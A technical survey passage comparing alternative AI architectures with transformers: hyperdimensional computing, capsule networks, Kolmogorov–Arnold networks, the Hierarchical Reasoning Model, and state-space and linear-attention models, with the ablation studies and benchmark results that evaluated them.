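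Energy use depends heavily on the length of the vectors. Encoding one MNIST image with 10,000 components takes 7.84 million additions, or 0.24 microjoules at the 0.03 picojoules per 8-bit addition that Pan and colleagues used for their spiking models. A conventional network with 100 hidden neurons reads about 98% of digits correctly and needs 79,400 multiply-add operations, or 0.018 microjoules at their 8-bit figure. Adding single bits takes perhaps an eighth of the energy of an 8-bit addition, but the long vectors would still use more energy than the conventional network. Dejonghe and Leroux's trained vectors reach 94.5% with only 64 components, and by the same estimate use less than a tenth of the conventional network's energy. This rough count leaves out memory traffic, but it suggests that the energy savings come from short, trained vectors, which have lost the redundancy that protects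 against faults. Consistent with this, Ma, Hao and Jiao conclude in *Hyperdimensional Computing vs. Neural Networks* that the method is smaller and more energy-efficient than neural networks but learns less well in sophisticated applications.

Transparency is the best-supported claim. Anyone can query a record, and when a computation fails, the algebra can be used to find out why. Kanerva encoded the rule that if *x* is a brother of *y* and *y* is a brother of *z*, then *x* is a brother of *z*. When he applied it to three new people, it returned one of the premises instead of the conclusion. He traced the fault to a term in the rule that copies its input. But this transparency depends on people choosing the roles and fillers, and nobody has a list of roles that covers everything in ordinary text.

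*Vector Symbolic Architectures as a Computing Framework for Emerging Hardware* (2021) sketches ways to show that the operations of hyperdimensional computing are computationally universal, meaning that they can carry out any computation. Universality is a weak requirement that a few simple logic gates with enough memory also meet, and it provides no method for learning the program. In 2009, Kanerva wrote that computers had yet to master "flexible learning, language use, and understanding", and argued that brainlike performance very likely requires a brainlike architecture. Large language models have since become good at language without hypervectors, which is evidence against that argument.

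### Raven's matrices

The field's strongest result comes from a hybrid that Hersche, Zeqiri and colleagues (2022) built by joining a conventional image network to a reasoning stage made from hypervectors. They described it in *A Neuro-vector-symbolic Architecture for Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices*, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2023. Raven's matrices are an intelligence test in which a 3 × 3 grid of pictures follows hidden rules and the test-taker picks the missing last picture from eight candidates.

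The image network, a ResNet-18, learns to turn each picture into a vector of 512 components. Each of the 5 × 6 × 10 × 22 = 6,600 possible objects has a fixed target vector, made by binding random vectors for its type, size, colour and position. The target for a picture with several objects is the bundle of their vectors. An output with one component per object would need 6,600 components rather than 512. Comparing the network's output with all 6,600 vectors gives a probability for each attribute of the picture.

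The reasoning stage then tests rules by doing arithmetic on vectors. It represents a number *v* as a random vector **e** raised to the power *v*. Binding two such vectors adds their exponents, so binding the vectors for 2 and 3 gives the vector for 5.

If the third picture in each row has as many objects as the first two combined, binding the vectors of the first two should give the vector of the third. The system scores each possible rule this way, applies the most likely one to the last row, and picks the candidate closest to the result. A bundle can hold several possible values weighted by their probabilities, so the calculation preserves uncertainty.

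Bundling also greatly reduces the search. On a 3 × 3 grid of objects, one kind of rule about positions has more than 260 million versions, which an earlier symbolic method had to try one by one. Given the correct attributes, that method took 10.7 days to work through 2,000 puzzles and solved 97.5% of them. The vector method took 63 minutes and solved 96.9%.

Trained from images, the whole system scored 87.7% on the RAVEN dataset, half a point above the best conventional network. It scored 88.1% on I-RAVEN, which removes a flaw that let networks guess from the answer choices alone, and led by 4.2 points there. On a third dataset, PGM, it scored 68.3%, close to the best rival. But Hersche and colleagues had programmed the possible rules by hand and told the system during training which rules applied. The conventional network had less help with the reasoning. *Probabilistic Abduction for Visual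 Abstract Reasoning via Learning Rules in Vector-symbolic Architectures* (2024) addresses the first problem with a system that learns the rules.

General models have since caught up on the standard test, at least when the puzzles are given as text. In 2025 Giacomo Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues gave I-RAVEN puzzles in this form to two general models. OpenAI's o3-mini got 86.6% right and DeepSeek's R1 got 80.6%, while a newer vector-based system got 98.6%. On a harder version with longer rows, larger ranges of values and simulated errors of perception, o3-mini fell to 17.0%, close to the 12.5% expected from guessing, while the vector-based system still got 88.0%. Both general models are well behind the frontier of December 2026, so their scores are out of date. The comparison also favours the vector-based system, which was designed for exactly this kind of puzzle. But it shows that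 exact algebra can stay accurate where a learned procedure fails.

### Attention as a form of binding

Some researchers now argue that transformers already do something similar. *Attention as Binding* (2025) interprets queries and keys as roles, values as fillers, and attention as a soft, approximate form of unbinding. Querying a record returns the right filler plus noise, and the clean-up memory then picks the nearest known vector. The softmax in attention does a similar job, because if one key matches the query much better than the others, its weight approaches 1 and the output is almost exactly that key's value.

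The important difference from a transformer is that a record squeezes all its pairs into one vector, so they interfere with each other. By Plate's formula, recalling any of 128,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, with a 1% chance of error, would take a vector of about 15 million numbers. A transformer keeps every key and value separately, which avoids the interference, but its memory grows with the text. Linear attention is closer to the older idea, since its running summary is a sum of products of keys and values, the kind of table Plate set out to compress.

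Many transformers also mark a token's position by rotating its query and key through angles proportional to that position. This is mathematically the same as binding with successive powers of a fixed vector, a method Plate proposed in 1995 for storing sequences. The rotation method was developed independently of his work, and attention came out of work on machine translation in 2014. Hyperdimensional computing, like Hopfield's memory networks, therefore explains mainstream components but did not produce them.

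Vector methods may be more useful for studying transformers. *Hyperdimensional Probe* (2025) translates a language model's internal activity into hypervectors for known concepts, so researchers can check which concepts are active just before and after the model writes an answer. In the paper's own comparison, its results are cleaner than those of sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of features from the activity without a preset list of concepts. A method like this one needs such a list, so it could miss a concept that isn't on it.

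Hyperdimensional computing barely qualifies for the niche-use class. Cognitive scientists outside the founding groups rely on it to model the mind. Spaun, a simulated brain of 2.5 million spiking neurons that Chris Eliasmith and colleagues presented in 2012, uses Plate's binding operation. Engineers keep proposing low-power uses, but these are mostly research prototypes. *AMS-HD* (2026), for example, proposes using the method to detect acute mountain sickness. No known frontier model uses it by design. If mathematical resemblance counted as well as descent, hyperdimensional computing would move up to the absorbed class, because attention and rotary position embeddings resemble it. Of the rivals covered so far, it is the only one whose class would clearly change.

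## Capsule networks, Kolmogorov–Arnold networks and the Hierarchical Reasoning Model

Capsule networks, Kolmogorov–Arnold networks and the Hierarchical Reasoning Model all came from within deep learning. Their inventors kept backpropagation and GPUs and changed only part of the usual design, which makes these proposals easier to test than spiking chips or reservoirs. In a test called an ablation, a researcher can replace the new part with an ordinary one, keep everything else the same, and see how much of the gain disappears. Each proposal attracted wide attention within weeks and later went through tests of this kind.

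### Capsules and routing by agreement

A convolutional network applies the same filters at every position, so it copes well when an object moves across the image. It has no comparable mechanism for rotation, tilt or changes in size. To handle these it needs extra filters or training images, and the number needed grows exponentially with the number of ways an object can vary. *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (Sabour, Frosst and Hinton, 2017) proposed a different unit to avoid this growth. Geoffrey Hinton was already one of the best-known researchers in deep learning.

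A capsule is a small group of neurons whose outputs form a vector. The vector's length, always below 1, stands for the probability that a particular object or part is present. Its direction describes how the thing appears, for example its slant or thickness. Each capsule *i* multiplies its vector *u* by a learned matrix to predict the vector of each capsule *j* in the layer above. The upper capsule takes a weighted sum of these predictions, or votes, and squashes its length:

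$$\hat{u}_{j|i} = W_{ij}\,u_i, \qquad s_j = \sum_i c_{ij}\,\hat{u}_{j|i}, \qquad v_j = \frac{\|s_j\|^2}{1+\|s_j\|^2}\,\frac{s_j}{\|s_j\|}$$

The network recomputes the links *c* for every image, by a procedure called routing by agreement, rather than learning them in training. Each lower capsule starts by dividing its output equally among the upper capsules. The network then scores agreement by taking the dot product of each vote and the upper capsule's current vector. It adds this score to a running total and turns the totals into new shares with a softmax.

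Suppose one capsule responds to eyes and another to mouths, and the layer above has one capsule for faces and one for houses. The eye and mouth capsules both vote (2, 0) for the face, because the eye and the mouth are where a face would have them. Their votes for the house are (2, 0) and (−2, 0). In the first round every link has a weight of 0.5, so the weighted votes for the face add up to (2, 0), which squashing shortens to a length of 0.8, and those for the house add up to zero. The agreement is 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 for the face and 0 for the house, so the softmax sends 83% of each lower capsule's output to the face. By the third round the share is 97% and the face capsule's length is 0.94. Sabour and colleagues hoped that repeating this over several layers would assign every part in an image to its whole, much as a grammar diagram does for the words in a sentence.

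On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the capsule network misread 0.25% of the 10,000 test images, while an ordinary convolutional network misread 0.39%. The capsule network was also smaller, with 8.2 million weights against 35.4 million. Part of the gain came from an extra training task, in which the network had to redraw each digit from the vector of the correct capsule. Without this task, the error rate was 0.35% with three rounds of routing and 0.34% with one.

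The results on harder variants of MNIST were more striking. On pairs of heavily overlapping digits, the capsule network's error was 5.2%, against 8.1% for the ordinary network. Sabour and colleagues also trained both kinds of network on digits that were only shifted, then tested them on AffNIST, whose digits are also rotated, stretched and slanted. The capsule network got 79% right and the ordinary one 66%.

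On CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs, an ensemble of seven capsule networks had an error rate of 10.6%. Sabour and colleagues noted that convolutional networks had done about as well when first tried on these images, but by 2017 good ones had error rates below 4%. They attributed the weaker result to the photographs' varied backgrounds, because a capsule network tries to account for everything in the picture. They still expected capsule networks to outperform convolutional ones after many small improvements, and compared the state of the research to that of recurrent networks for speech recognition around 2000.

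### Taking the routing out

In *Capsule Networks Need an Improved Routing Algorithm*, Paik, Kwak and Kim (2019) attached capsule layers to ResNet-34, a standard image network. They compared five published routing methods with two controls, one that gave every link the same strength and one that set the strengths at random. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs.

| Routing method | Equal links | Random links | 3 rounds of routing | 10 rounds of routing |
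|---|---|---|---|---|
| CapsNet (the 2017 method) | 90.9% | 91.1% | 88.4% | 86.5% |
| EMCaps (Hinton's 2018 revision) | 93.0% | 93.2% | 92.6% | 92.4% |
| OptimCaps | 93.4% | 93.3% | 93.2% | 92.3% |
| GroupCaps | 91.4% | 91.3% | 91.5% | 90.3% |
| AttnCaps | 93.2% | 93.1% | 70.3% | 42.6% |

Only GroupCaps beat its control versions, and its margin was smaller than the usual variation between its own runs. More rounds of routing made results worse, which should not happen if routing matches parts to wholes. Routing also didn't help with rotated digits, where capsules were supposed to be strongest. After training on digits rotated by up to 30 degrees, the 2017 method recognised 59% of digits rotated by any angle, while a version with equal links recognised 62%.

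Gu, Tresp and Hu (2021), in *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network*, re-examined the baseline in the original comparison. The convolutional network that scored 66% on AffNIST lacked global average pooling, which averages each feature over the whole image and makes a network much less sensitive to where things are. Most image networks of the time had it. Gu and colleagues took the capsule network's two convolutional layers, added only this pooling and an output layer, and stopped training at the same MNIST accuracy as before, about 99.2%. This network scored 94.1% on AffNIST with 5.3 million weights, against the capsule network's 79% with 13.5 million. In a simplified capsule network, turning routing on lowered the score from 93.6% to 90.1%. Some capsule ingredients did help, such as reconstructing the input, but an ordinary network can use those too.

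The most thorough study, *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues, 2023), explains why bigger capsule networks failed. The team trained 121 designs on AffNIST and CIFAR-10 but did not find the promised hierarchy of parts. In a typical network with 16 capsules per layer, a capsule in the second or third layer sent its output to fewer than two different targets on average, whatever the image showed. Because the routing was nearly fixed, it could hardly describe how the parts of a particular image fit together.

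Many capsules also stopped working during training. In the fourth layer of that network 63% were dead, meaning their vectors stayed close to zero for every image, and in other designs up to 84% were. Mitterreiter and colleagues traced this to the gradients. The gradient for a capsule's weight matrix is proportional to the capsule's output, and the gradient for the capsule is proportional to its matrix, so once both are small, neither can grow back.

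Routing makes this worse because each lower capsule divides a fixed amount of output among the upper capsules, and some get almost nothing. In a transformer, the attention shares instead add up to one for each receiving token, so every token gets a full portion of input. The best capsule model that Mitterreiter and colleagues knew of reached 60.1% on ImageNet, when the best transformers and convolutional networks were at about 90%.

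### The same network on a GPU

Capsule researchers had a good excuse for some of this. In *Machine learning systems are stuck in a rut* (2019), Paul Barham and Michael Isard of Google described their attempts to run capsule networks. According to the survey *Learning with Capsules* (2022), Barham and Isard's convolutional capsule model needed about a quarter of the arithmetic and a sixteenth of the weights of an ordinary convolutional network, but it ran significantly slower and ran out of memory at much smaller sizes.

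Barham and Isard explain that arranging instructions well on a GPU is so difficult that engineers hand-tune only a few large operations, mainly matrix multiplication and standard convolution, and everything else has to be built from those. Capsule layers multiply many small matrices, which matches none of the tuned operations. The fastest workaround they found was to rearrange the data until it did match, which copied about a hundred times more data than the calculation needed. Compilers that generate new operations automatically did not yet solve the problem. After an hour of searching, one produced an ordinary convolution that was still eight times slower than the tuned version. Capsules ran reasonably well on a CPU.

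Hooker used this case as evidence that specialised chips make unusual ideas expensive to try. That explains why few people built large capsule networks, but not Paik and colleagues' results, because they measured accuracy and their dummies used the same layers and hardware as the routing methods. Capsules also have a memory problem that no chip would remove. Linking the original network's 1,152 lower capsules to ten digit capsules takes a separate 8 × 16 matrix for every pair, or about 1.5 million weights. Linking them to another 1,152 capsules in the same way would take 170 million.

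### Functions on the connections

A Kolmogorov–Arnold network, or KAN, changes what a connection does. In an ordinary network, which this literature calls a multilayer perceptron or MLP, a connection has a single weight and the fixed function sits in the neuron. In a KAN, each connection applies its own learned function of one variable and the neuron only adds. The idea comes from a theorem that Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold proved in the 1950s. Any continuous function of *d* inputs, each between 0 and 1, can be written as

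$$f(x_1,\dots,x_d) = \sum_{i=1}^{2d+1}\Phi_i\left(\sum_{j=1}^{d}\varphi_{ij}(x_j)\right)$$

where every Φ and φ is a function of a single number. So addition is the only operation that ever has to combine two variables. Multiplication, for example, becomes

$$xy = \tfrac14(x+y)^2 - \tfrac14(x-y)^2$$

which needs two sums and two squared terms.

The theorem is less useful than it looks, because the functions it guarantees can be extremely jagged, and no training method would find them. In April 2024 Ziming Liu and colleagues therefore kept the functions smooth and stacked more layers than the theorem requires, which means that the theorem inspires their networks but doesn't vouch for them. According to *On Training of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2024), one connection computes a function of the form

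$$a\,g(x) + b\left(c_1B_1(x) + c_2B_2(x) + \dots + c_nB_n(x)\right)$$

Here *g* is an ordinary fixed curve, *a* and *b* are scaling weights, and each *B* is a B-spline, a smooth bump that covers a short stretch of the number line. Training sets the height *c* of each bump, which shapes the connection's curve. A common setting uses eight bumps. With the two scaling weights, each connection then has ten trained numbers, compared with one in an MLP.

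Liu and colleagues reported that on a physics equation, a KAN with two layers of width 10 was 100 times more accurate than an MLP with four layers of width 100, and had about 100 parameters rather than 10,000. They also argued that people could read a trained KAN by recognising each curve as a familiar function, such as a sine or a square, and that KANs forget less when they learn something new. They presented KANs as a promising alternative to MLPs in general, which is a large claim because MLPs are so widely used, including in the feed-forward step of every transformer.

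Three months later, *KAN or MLP* (Yu, Yu and Wang, 2024) compared the two kinds of network with either the same number of parameters or the same amount of arithmetic, on standard machine-learning datasets, images, sound, text and mathematical formulas. Matching matters a lot because a KAN layer with ten parameters per connection needs 100,000 to join 100 neurons to 100 others, enough for an MLP layer joining 316 neurons to 316. The MLP generally did better on everything except formulas. KANs also forgot more than MLPs in a standard test that adds new classes one group at a time.

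Yu and colleagues then replaced the MLP's fixed activation function with a learnable B-spline. The MLP now matched or beat the KAN on formulas, but the spline made little difference on the other tasks. The KAN's advantage on formulas therefore came from its learnable curves, and it didn't matter much whether these were on the connections or in the neurons.

### A niche in scientific formulas

It makes sense that formulas suit these networks, since scientific formulas are mostly built from smooth functions of one variable, like the squares in the multiplication example. A spline of the usual kind can reproduce a square exactly over the range it covers, while an MLP with the common bent-line function has to approximate it with many straight pieces. Language follows no short formula, so language models gain nothing obvious from this advantage.

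Even within science, the size of the KAN's advantage depends on how carefully researchers tune the MLP. *Neural variational Skyrmions as a topological benchmark* (2026) uses networks to find the lowest-energy form of a skyrmion, a stable twisted pattern in a physical field. The KAN reached an energy 9 × 10⁻⁴ lower than an MLP with default settings. Against an MLP with a better fixed activation function and a tuned learning rate, the difference was below 10⁻⁴, and which network was ahead depended on whether the training budget was set in epochs or seconds. The KAN was more parameter-efficient at sizes from about 400 to 10,000 parameters, and the researchers still consider it the safer default for this problem.

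Other comparisons also found small differences in both directions. In *Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction* (2026), the best MLP was slightly but consistently more accurate than the best KAN, though the KAN was much smaller and faster to train. The best recent result for KANs is on tabular data, in *Is the Statistical Advantage Worth the Cost?* (2026). KANs were more accurate on 9 of 12 datasets and ahead on 10 by the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms. If the two methods were equally good, one or the other would get a lead at least that large about 15% of the time on accuracy and 4% of the time on F1, so the evidence that KANs are better on tabular data is suggestive but not conclusive.

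Scientists in many fields have used KANs. The review *Scientific Machine Learning with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) covers uses including predicting how sand deforms under load, the properties of battery electrolytes and the traffic on a satellite network. *KAA* (2025), which builds KANs into neural networks for graphs, cites KANs' success in recovering formulas and solving differential equations but warns that they can be hard to make work well in practical applications.

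### Two modules at two speeds

In June 2025 Guan Wang and colleagues at Sapient, a company in Singapore, published the paper *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (HRM). Discussions of it on X soon passed four million views. Large language models usually solve hard problems by writing out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. HRM instead works on the problem in its internal state, without producing text. Wang and colleagues based the design on the brain, where some regions work more slowly than others.

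HRM has two modules, both made of transformer layers. The slow one, *H*, is meant to plan, and the fast one, *L*, to work out details. *Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a pass as *N*ₕ slow cycles of *N*ₗ fast steps each. If *x* is the encoded puzzle, the two states change at step *i* roughly as follows:

$$z_L^{(i)} = F_L\left(z_L^{(i-1)},\,z_H^{(i-1)},\,x\right), \qquad z_H^{(i)} = \begin{cases}F_H\left(z_H^{(i-1)},\,z_L^{(i)}\right) & \text{if } i \text{ is a multiple of } N_L\\[2pt] z_H^{(i-1)} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

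With two cycles of two steps, one pass runs the fast module four times and the slow module twice. An outer loop repeats this pass up to 16 times, for up to 96 module runs on one puzzle. After each pass, the model produces a complete answer and a score used to decide whether to stop. If it continues, the next pass starts from the previous pass's final states.

HRM has 27 million weights, thousands of times fewer than a large language model, and Wang and colleagues trained it on about 1,000 examples per task. It solved difficult Sudokus and mazes and scored 41% on the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the coloured-grid test that researchers also tried to solve with neural cellular automata. Wang and colleagues called it a viable alternative to chain-of-thought reasoning and a step towards a foundation for universal computation.

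### Hierarchy or repetition

ARC Prize, the organisation that runs ARC-AGI, tested HRM in August 2025. Its report, *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, gives a score of 32% on 100 hidden puzzles and 2% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the benchmark. The 32% score is good for so small a model, and the nine-point drop from public to hidden puzzles doesn't suggest that HRM had merely fitted the public set.

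The researchers then found that HRM's hierarchy contributed little. They replaced its two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept the rest of the training procedure. Without any tuning, the transformer came within about five points of HRM, and with a single pass of the outer loop the two were level. HRM also does more computation than a transformer with the same number of weights, which may account for part of the five-point gap.

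The outer loop, which the original publication had described only briefly, mattered far more. Going from one pass to two raised the score by 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled it. Most of the benefit came from training with the loop. A model trained with 16 passes but tested with only one beat a model trained with one pass by more than 15 points. ARC Prize points out that the Universal Transformer, from 2018, already repeated a transformer in this way and had a similar rule for stopping.

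The tests also revealed a limit that wasn't apparent from the headline score. When HRM answers a puzzle, its input is the puzzle's grid and identification number, without the solved examples. It has to learn during training which transformation belongs to each number, so its training data must include the solved examples of every test puzzle, though not the answers it is scored on. When ARC Prize removed all other puzzles from the training data, the public score fell only from 41% to 31%, so most of HRM's performance came from training on the test puzzles' own examples. HRM can't attempt a puzzle it hasn't trained on, whereas general-purpose models take the examples as input and can answer without first training on the puzzle.

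A second weakness is that HRM's reasoning can get stuck on a wrong answer. To save memory, Wang and colleagues trained HRM as if its internal states settle at a fixed point, a state that further updates leave unchanged. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) found that this assumption fails in practice. A puzzle can have several fixed points, some of which are wrong answers, and HRM tends to stay at the first one it reaches. Changes based on this diagnosis improved HRM's results considerably.

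### Smaller successors

If the hierarchy adds little, a model without it should do as well. In October 2025 Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau published the Tiny Recursive Model, which replaces HRM's two modules with one network of 7 million weights. ARC Prize lists the model at 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, and gave the paper describing it the first prize for papers in its 2025 competition. According to *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025), training the model took more than 48 hours on four high-end GPUs, well beyond what the competition allowed.

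The Tiny Recursive Model inherited HRM's dependence on identification numbers. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that a blank or wrong number reduced the model's accuracy to zero. The published score also relied on a vote over 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle, such as rotated or recoloured versions, which added almost 11 points over a single attempt.

*What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (September 2026) is the best current comparison of these models. With two attempts per puzzle, its strongest model solved 59.5% of ARC-AGI-1 and 11.7% of ARC-AGI-2. Models that repeat their computation did much better than a control without repetition on Sudoku and mazes, but the control was already competitive on ARC-AGI-1. The 59.5% is still below the score of OpenAI's o3 preview from 2024, and frontier models have since gone far beyond both. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* appeared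 in November 2026.

Models in this family would also be harder to supervise than today's chatbots. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model reasoning in internal states doesn't write out its steps, which are what people can check most easily.

### What the tests share, and the outcomes

In all three cases, the part that gave the proposal its name contributed little, and ordinary networks could use the parts that did help: average pooling and the redrawing task for capsules, a spline for KANs, and the repeated passes for HRM. The first careful test came almost two years after the capsule paper (Paik and colleagues), three months after the first KANs (Yu and colleagues), and about two months after HRM (ARC Prize). All of these tests used small networks, so a part that is useless at 27 million weights could in principle matter at a trillion, but nobody has shown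 this for any of the three.

Capsule networks belong in the no-lasting-use class. Mathematicians still study them, and *The Convergence of Dynamic Routing between Capsules* (2025) proves that the original routing procedure converges. The survey of capsules lists strong benchmark results in detecting forged audio, but these don't show that anyone depends on the method. The survey also compares routing to attention, since both measure agreement between vectors. This similarity can't count as mainstream deep learning absorbing an idea from capsules, because the transformer appeared four months before the capsule paper.

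Kolmogorov–Arnold networks are in niche use, since scientists outside Liu's group use them to find formulas and solve differential equations. This classification is provisional because the method is less than three years old and many of those applications are demonstrations.

It is too early to judge the Hierarchical Reasoning Model. No known frontier model uses it or its successors, and nobody appears to rely on them outside research. If a frontier laboratory adopted repeated passes through the same layers, the Universal Transformer would deserve at least as much credit as the Hierarchical Reasoning Model.

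## State-space models and linear attention

State-space models and linear attention replace the transformer's pairwise comparisons with a running summary of fixed size, so their computation grows in proportion to the length of a text rather than to its square. No other recent rival has come as close to the frontier. Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, uses linear attention in 69 of its 93 layers and ordinary attention in the other 24, so whether it counts as a success for the rival approach depends on how one classifies hybrids.

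### From a growing list to a fixed table

For each token it processes, a transformer takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token so far. Over *n* tokens this adds up to 1 + 2 + … + *n*, or about *n*²/2 dot products, which is half a million for 1,000 tokens and half a trillion for a million. The model must also keep every token's key and value in memory, in a store called the KV cache, because a later query might match any of them.

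The softmax rules out a shortcut. Its exponential ties each query to each key, so the model cannot add up the keys before it knows the query. In 2020 Angelos Katharopoulos and colleagues replaced the exponential with a product ψ(*q*)·ψ(*k*), where ψ is a simple function that keeps every entry positive. If we leave out the denominator, which only rescales the result, the new vector for token *i* becomes

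$$\sum_{j\le i}\left(\psi(k_j)\cdot\psi(q_i)\right)v_j = \Big(\sum_{j\le i} v_j\,\psi(k_j)^T\Big)\psi(q_i) = S_i\,\psi(q_i), \qquad S_i = S_{i-1} + v_i\,\psi(k_i)^T$$

The query is now outside the sum, which leaves a table *S* whose size does not depend on the length of the text. Linear attention is therefore a recurrent network in which each token adds the product of its value and key to the table, and a query reads the table with one multiplication.

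Values stored in the same table can interfere with each other. Suppose *S* has two columns, and the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) store the values 5 and 7. Then *S* is (5, 7), and each key returns its own value exactly. If a third token stores the value 2 under the key (0.6, 0.8), *S* becomes (6.2, 8.6), and the third key returns 10.6 instead of 2. The early versions suffered from this interference. According to Raschka, these versions lowered accuracy, and he never saw one in a leading open-weight model.

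Gated DeltaNet, the version that several laboratories now use, erases before it writes:

$$S_t = \alpha_t\,S_{t-1}\left(I - \beta_t\,k_t k_t^T\right) + v_t\,k_t^T$$

The model computes α and β from the current token. α sets how much of the whole table to keep, and β sets how much of the old content under the token's key to remove. With both at 1, the third token in the example changes the table to (1.04, 1.72), and its key returns exactly 2. But the first key now returns 1.04 instead of 5. The delta rule can only change which facts are retrieved inaccurately, because two columns cannot hold all three.

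### The state-space update and Mamba

State-space models come from control theory, where engineers describe a machine by a state that changes with each input:

$$h_t = A_t\,h_{t-1} + B_t\,x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t\,h_t$$

Here *x* is the input, *h* the state and *y* the output. This is Jaeger's reservoir without the tanh and with trained matrices instead of random ones. S4, a model that Albert Gu and colleagues published in its final form in 2022, used the same matrices at every step and started training from an *A* designed to preserve past inputs well.

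Fixed matrices make every input fade on the same schedule, whatever comes after it. If the state is a single number and *A* is 0.9, only 0.5% of an input remains after 50 more tokens. Mamba, which Gu and Tri Dao published in December 2023, computes the update from the current token, a method they called selection. At a filler word it can set *A* to 0.999 and *B* close to zero, so 95% of an earlier input remains after 50 such words. At the start of an unrelated document it can set *A* close to zero and clear the state.

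Mamba also trains quickly on GPUs, unlike the recurrent networks that transformers displaced. Because its update is linear in the state, two consecutive updates combine into one of the same form. A GPU can merge neighbouring steps in pairs, then merge the pairs, and process a million steps in about 20 rounds. Older recurrent networks apply a tanh between steps, which prevents this merging. In 2024 Dao and Gu showed that state-space models and linear attention belong to one mathematical family, and engineers now treat them as variations on the same layer.

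### Operations and memory at two lengths

A layer of ordinary size might have 32 heads (parallel copies of the attention calculation), with 128 numbers in each key and each value. Full attention in this layer needs 4,096 *n*² multiplications for a text of *n* tokens, half to compute the scores and half to blend the values. Simple linear attention writes to and reads from one 128 × 128 table per head, which takes about a million multiplications per token. With either method, the layer uses another 201 million or so multiplications per token to produce the queries, keys and values and to run the feed-forward network.

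| Per layer | 1,000 tokens | 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplications, full attention | 4.1 billion | 4.1 quadrillion |
| Multiplications, linear attention | 1.05 billion | 1.05 trillion |
| Multiplications, rest of the layer | 201 billion | 201 trillion |
| Memory, full attention | 16 MB | 16 GB |
| Memory, linear attention | 1 MB | 1 MB |

At 1,000 tokens, switching to linear attention saves about 1.5% of the layer's arithmetic, which nobody would notice. At a million tokens it cuts the total 21-fold. (The ratios of 1.24 and 245 that follow from the formula of Fichtl and colleagues are higher because the formula leaves out constant factors.)

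Memory is the stronger argument for linear attention. The KV cache outgrows the fixed table after 64 tokens, and at a million tokens a model with 60 such layers would need almost a terabyte for a single conversation. Developers greatly reduce this by letting heads share keys and values or by compressing them. Even so, Raschka puts the cache of Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.6, which uses compressed full attention throughout, at 68.6 kilobytes per token, against 27 for Kimi K3. At a million tokens that would be about 70 gigabytes for K2.6 and 28 for K3, even though K3 has 50% more layers.

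### What a fixed state forgets

As in the two-column example, the size of the key limits how much a head can store. A key of 128 numbers can point in at most 128 mutually perpendicular directions, so one head can store at most 128 values without interference. If a head stored 1,000 tokens under random keys without erasing anything, the interference on reading one back would be about 2.8 times as large as the value itself. Trained keys are far from random, and storage is spread across many heads and layers, but a long enough text will still exceed the table's capacity.

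Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove a general version in *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis*. A model that must be able to recall any of *N* independent facts of *b* bits each needs a state that grows in proportion to *N* × *b*, however well it is trained. In a small experiment, a recurrent model with a state of 64 numbers got 99.4% of exact retrievals wrong. With one layer of full attention added, it got none wrong. The paper notes that the comparison was not equal-budget, because the extra layer brings its own growing memory, which such recall requires.

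Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) at the Allen Institute for AI measured the weakness in a more realistic design. In *Olmo Hybrid*, they trained small models on short programs that define a list of zeros and ones and then look up one entry. A pure Gated DeltaNet model answered 83% correctly when the list had 64 entries and 68% when it had 128, where guessing would give 50%. The transformer was nearly perfect, and a hybrid of the two kinds of layer made no errors. A state of any practical size can hold far more than 128 bits, so the recurrent model must have failed long before it ran out of space, probably because it never learned to store the entries cleanly.

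Transformers have the opposite weakness. In another of the team's tests, a program repeatedly changes the values of a few variables, for example by swapping two of them, and the model has to give a final value. The transformer's accuracy dropped quickly as the number of updates grew, while Gated DeltaNet stayed nearly perfect. A transformer has the same number of layers however many updates it has to track. Theorists have shown, assuming a standard conjecture about circuits, that no fixed number of layers is enough for all such problems.

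The recurrent model's success depended on a small change to the update, which replaces β with 2β. As β approaches 1, the update's factor approaches the reflection *I* − 2*kk*ᵀ, which swaps two columns of the table when the key is (1, −1)/√2. Without the change, accuracy at 64 updates fell to 21%. In a third test, the model had to follow updates to a pointer and then look up the entry it pointed to. Only the hybrid with this change solved it at every difficulty. *Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence Models* (2026) proves a similar result for another lookup task. On that task, a pure state-space model needs a state that grows with the vocabulary and a pure transformer needs a working memory that grows with the text, while a small hybrid needs neither.

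These results overstate the transformer's handicap in everyday use, because today's reasoning models write out intermediate steps and each step gives the network another pass through all its layers. Chen and colleagues exclude written reasoning from their argument for this reason. A state-space model that has forgotten part of a text has no equally convenient remedy, apart from looking the text up again with an outside tool.

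### Equal-size comparisons

The best matched comparison at a useful size is also from Merrill and colleagues. Olmo 3 7B is an open transformer in which three quarters of the layers attend only to the last few thousand tokens. The team replaced those layers with Gated DeltaNet, kept full attention in every fourth layer, and trained the new model, Olmo Hybrid, on the same data with almost the same settings. Olmo Hybrid reached the same prediction error on web text with 35% fewer training tokens, and the same score on the MMLU exam with 49% fewer.

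The finished models were closer. After a second phase of training, the hybrid scored 43.1 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the exam, against 36.6 for the transformer, but the two were level on one held-out mathematics test and one held-out coding test. On RULER, the document-retrieval test, the hybrid scored lower than the transformer at 4,000 tokens (92.8 against 95.8) and higher at 64,000 (76.9 against 70.9). The team's headline score of 85.0 at 64,000 tokens came from a version that also changed how the model marks positions, so switching to the hybrid alone accounts for only six of the fourteen points gained over the transformer.

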